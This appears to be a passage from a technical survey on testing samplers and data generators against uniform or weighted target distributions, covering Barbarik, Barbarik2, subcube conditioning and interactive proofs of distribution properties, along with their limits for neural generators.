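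Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, present a test called Barbarik that does separate them. It avoids the √n limit because it can ask the sampler to choose between just two solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. Barbarik draws one solution, σ₁, from the sampler under test and another, σ₂, from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. It writes a new formula that allows only σ₁ and σ₂ as values of the original variables. Extra variables give both the same number of solutions and keep the new formula similar in structure to the old one.
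3. It runs the sampler on the new formula many times and counts how often σ₁ appears.
4. If the share is too far from one half, Barbarik rejects the sampler and outputs the new formula as evidence that anyone can check.

If no round leads to a rejection, Barbarik accepts.

The sampler that omits half of the solutions always draws the first solution, σ₁, from the half it produces. The trusted sampler draws σ₂ from the missing half with probability 1/2, and in that case the faulty sampler returns σ₁ every time. Each pair has an even chance of exposing the fault, so the probability that ten pairs all miss it is about 0.1%. These odds don't depend on the number of solutions, whereas a billion plain samples from 2¹⁰⁰ solutions would almost certainly have failed to reveal the fault.

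The guarantee has two parts. For a chosen error rate δ and tolerances ε < η, Barbarik

- accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if the sampler gives each of the n solutions a probability between (1 − ε)/n and (1 + ε)/n
- rejects with probability at least 1 − δ if the total variation distance from uniform is at least η/2

It needs on the order of 1/(η − ε)⁴ samples, apart from logarithmic factors.

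Chakraborty and Meel tried Barbarik on 101 formulas with up to about 2⁹⁰ solutions. It accepted UniGen2, which has a proven guarantee of near-uniformity, on every formula, using about 1.73 million samples each time. A test limited to plain sampling would need on the order of √n samples for a formula with n solutions, or about 35 trillion for the largest formulas. Barbarik rejected QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler, which have no such guarantee, on every formula, using at most 250 samples each time.

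Barbarik reached these verdicts with the loose settings ε = 0.6, η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, so the rejections were much stronger findings than the acceptances. A sampler that produced half of the solutions four times as often as the other half would have probabilities of 1.6/n and 0.4/n, and Barbarik would have to accept it at least 90% of the time.

The second part of the guarantee also depends on the assumption that, when given the new formula, the sampler chooses between σ₁ and σ₂ in the same proportion as it produces them for the original formula. A sampler could be fair on formulas with two permitted outcomes and badly skewed on others, and Barbarik would accept it. Chakraborty and Meel take the many rejections as support for the assumption, but rejecting two samplers is weak evidence that a third satisfies it, because a sampler that violated it could pass unnoticed. For UniGen2, the separate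 mathematical guarantee is better evidence.

Barbarik also relies on the trusted sampler, and *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) points out that its results are unreliable if that sampler isn't uniform. The same paper compares Barbarik with purely statistical tests. The two approaches agree on most samplers but disagree on Smarch.

### Targets that are not uniform

*On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extends the method to targets that give each solution its own weight. The extended test, Barbarik2, compares the share of σ₁ with the share that the weights predict. If σ₁ should be three times as likely as σ₂, the sampler should return it 75% of the time. Barbarik2 accepted the samplers with formal guarantees and rejected the others. It still needs an ideal sampler for the target, but ideal samplers are usually slow, so someone who has one may want to test a faster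 one.

The number of samples Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the tilt, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. This is a serious problem for ordinary tables. If each of 100 independent columns contains a yes 10% of the time, a row with no yeses is 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, times as likely as a row with a yes in every column. Barbarik2's bound is then far worse than the one for plain sampling, although most pairs of rows that occur differ much less in likelihood.

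Subcube conditioning, another kind of access, avoids the tilt. The tester fixes the values of some columns and the generator fills in the rest. According to *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025), Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty showed that roughly k² such samples are enough to test a distribution over k columns against any known target. For 100 columns that is 10,000 samples, before logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (2025) notes that sampling software can often provide this access.

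### Can a neural generator make these choices?

A GAN turns random numbers into a row and has no input for a logical formula, so Barbarik can't restrict it to two outcomes. Running the GAN until one of the two rows appears would take about 2⁹⁹ attempts if all 2¹⁰⁰ rows were equally likely. Some generators accept a condition, such as a category for one column. Barbarik assumes that adding a condition to a sampler doesn't change the relative proportions of the rows that meet it, but nothing guarantees this for these generators.

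Generators that can compute the probability of a given output are much easier to test. A language model's probability for a record is the product of its token probabilities, and a flow such as VeriFlow provides a density. The tester can then calculate the expected share of σ₁ without running the generator on a new formula.

In the earlier traffic example, the solver made one valid record 20 times as likely as another that should have been equally common. Among samples that match either record, the first would make up 95%, but the target distribution requires 50%. We can make this comparison because the example's target is known.

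A pair test can't show that a generator matches real patients, because no hospital can supply a thousand patients who each match one of two given records, and nobody can calculate how likely each record is in reality. A developer could still use the test to check whether a solver distorts a language model's output distribution, or whether a fast generator imitates a slow one.

### Proofs from someone who knows the distribution

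A company may know much more about its generator's distribution than its customers do. It might claim, for instance, that the generator can produce at least a billion different records. In an interactive proof, a party that knows the distribution (the prover) exchanges messages with a checker who has only a few samples, and tries to convince the checker that the claim is true. With high probability, the checker accepts a true claim from an honest prover and rejects a claim that is far from true, whatever the prover answers.

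Chiesa and Gur introduced such proofs for distributions. One of their protocols tests the claim that no two neighbouring numbers can both occur. The checker draws a number from the distribution, flips a coin and adds 1 if it lands heads. The checker sends the result to the prover and asks whether 1 was added.

Suppose the prover receives a 6. If only even numbers occur, the 6 can't be a shifted 5, so the prover knows the answer. If 5 and 6 are equally likely, the prover has to guess. For a distribution that is uniform over all numbers, a dishonest prover would answer 20 questions correctly about once in a million attempts. The protocol works only because the prover doesn't see the coin. In general, it needs a constant number of samples for a fixed ε, while testing the claim without a prover takes on the order of √n samples, up to logarithmic factors.

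Most claims don't allow such large savings. With a written proof that describes the entire distribution, a checker can verify any property using about √n samples, but the proof is about n log n long. For the claim that a distribution is uniform, a written proof of any length doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, which is still on the order of √n.

### How a checker catches false probabilities

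*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) gave the first efficient protocols for label-invariant properties, which depend on how large the probabilities are but not on which outcomes have them. Examples are the number of different outcomes, the distance from uniform, and the entropy, a measure of how varied the outcomes are. Estimating these properties without a prover takes about n/log n samples. With a prover, about √n are enough, but producing the proof took an impractical amount of computation.

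Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced the prover's work to roughly n steps. For each entry in a list of about √n outcomes, the checker flips a coin to decide whether to draw it from the distribution or uniformly from all possible outcomes. The prover receives the list without the coin flips and has to state the probability of each entry. The checker then runs two tests on the entries with the same stated probability q:

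- If these outcomes together make up a share v of the distribution, there should be v/q of them. The checker compares this number with their share among the uniformly drawn entries.
- The checker draws a fresh set of samples and counts how often it hits outcomes already on the list. Each should appear with probability q.

Suppose that half of the entries drawn from the distribution with a stated probability of 2 in a million really have a probability of 1 in a million, and the other half 3 in a million. The average is 2 in a million, so the second test detects no error. The first test depends on the average of the reciprocals, 1/1 and 1/3, which is 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2. Both averages can be right only if all the stated probabilities are right. The prover can't tell which of the two sources each entry on the list came from, so it can't give different answers to pass each test.

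This protocol could expose a generator that produces far fewer distinct records than its vendor claims. It can't show that the records resemble real ones, because replacing each distinct record with its own piece of nonsense would leave all label-invariant properties unchanged.

Later protocols can also verify claims about which records occur. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers every property that a circuit with few layers can decide from a full list of probabilities. However, the checker needs about n^(18/19) samples for n possible records, which is only about 40 times fewer than n when each record has 100 yes-or-no columns.

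Herman and Rothblum (2024), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, reduce this to about √n/ε² for any property that a computer can decide from the full list in a reasonable time. They assume that the prover has limited computing power and can't find two inputs for which a certain cryptographic function gives the same result. In their bound, n can also be the number of outcomes that actually occur instead of all conceivable ones, so for a data set of a million people, √n is only 1,000. But the distribution must be guaranteed to have no more than a million outcomes even if the prover is lying, and an untested generator provides no such guarantee.

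### Results from 2025 and 2026

Biswas and colleagues combine a prover with the pair comparisons that Barbarik uses. Pair comparisons alone can miss a lack of variety. If one generator outputs 1,000 records equally often and another outputs a million records equally often, any two records from the same generator are equally likely in both cases. Barbarik avoids this problem by drawing σ₂ from the target, but a checker measuring the variety of an unknown distribution has no target to draw from.

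In the new protocol, the prover first helps the checker establish the approximate probabilities of a few outcomes. The checker then estimates the probabilities of other outcomes by comparing them with these. The number of samples and comparisons grows only as a power of log n, and log₂ n is about 100 for the table with 100 columns. Without a prover, testing some label-invariant properties requires at least about n^(1/3) comparisons.

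The table compares the main protocols, ignoring logarithmic factors in the square roots and the dependence on ε.

| Protocol | Properties | Samples or comparisons by the checker | Length of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur, written proof | any | √n | n log n |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | label-invariant | √n | √n |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2024, with cryptography | almost any | √n | √n |
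| Biswas and colleagues, 2025 | label-invariant | a power of log n | √n |

The last protocol makes the checker's sampling affordable, but for 100 columns the messages would still have to contain about 10¹⁵ records.

The prover's work is also hard to reduce. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, study claims such as "this distribution is uniform over some set of outcomes". Without a prover, testing this claim takes about n^(2/3) samples. They prove that with a prover, either the checker still needs about that many samples or an honest prover needs on the order of n. The result assumes the prover learns about the distribution from samples. A language model's owner could instead calculate the probability of each record on the checker's list, which is all the 2023 protocol requires of an honest prover. The checker would still need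 about √n samples.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory in other directions. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* combines verification with differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* considers an unknown distribution together with a function that both the prover and the checker can query. An honest prover has only the same kinds of access as the checker, but the checker must be able to catch a dishonest prover who knows everything.

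Nobody appears to have applied Barbarik, its successors or these interactive proofs to a neural generator of realistic size. The experiments with Barbarik and Barbarik2 tested samplers for logical formulas, and the results on interactive proofs are theoretical.
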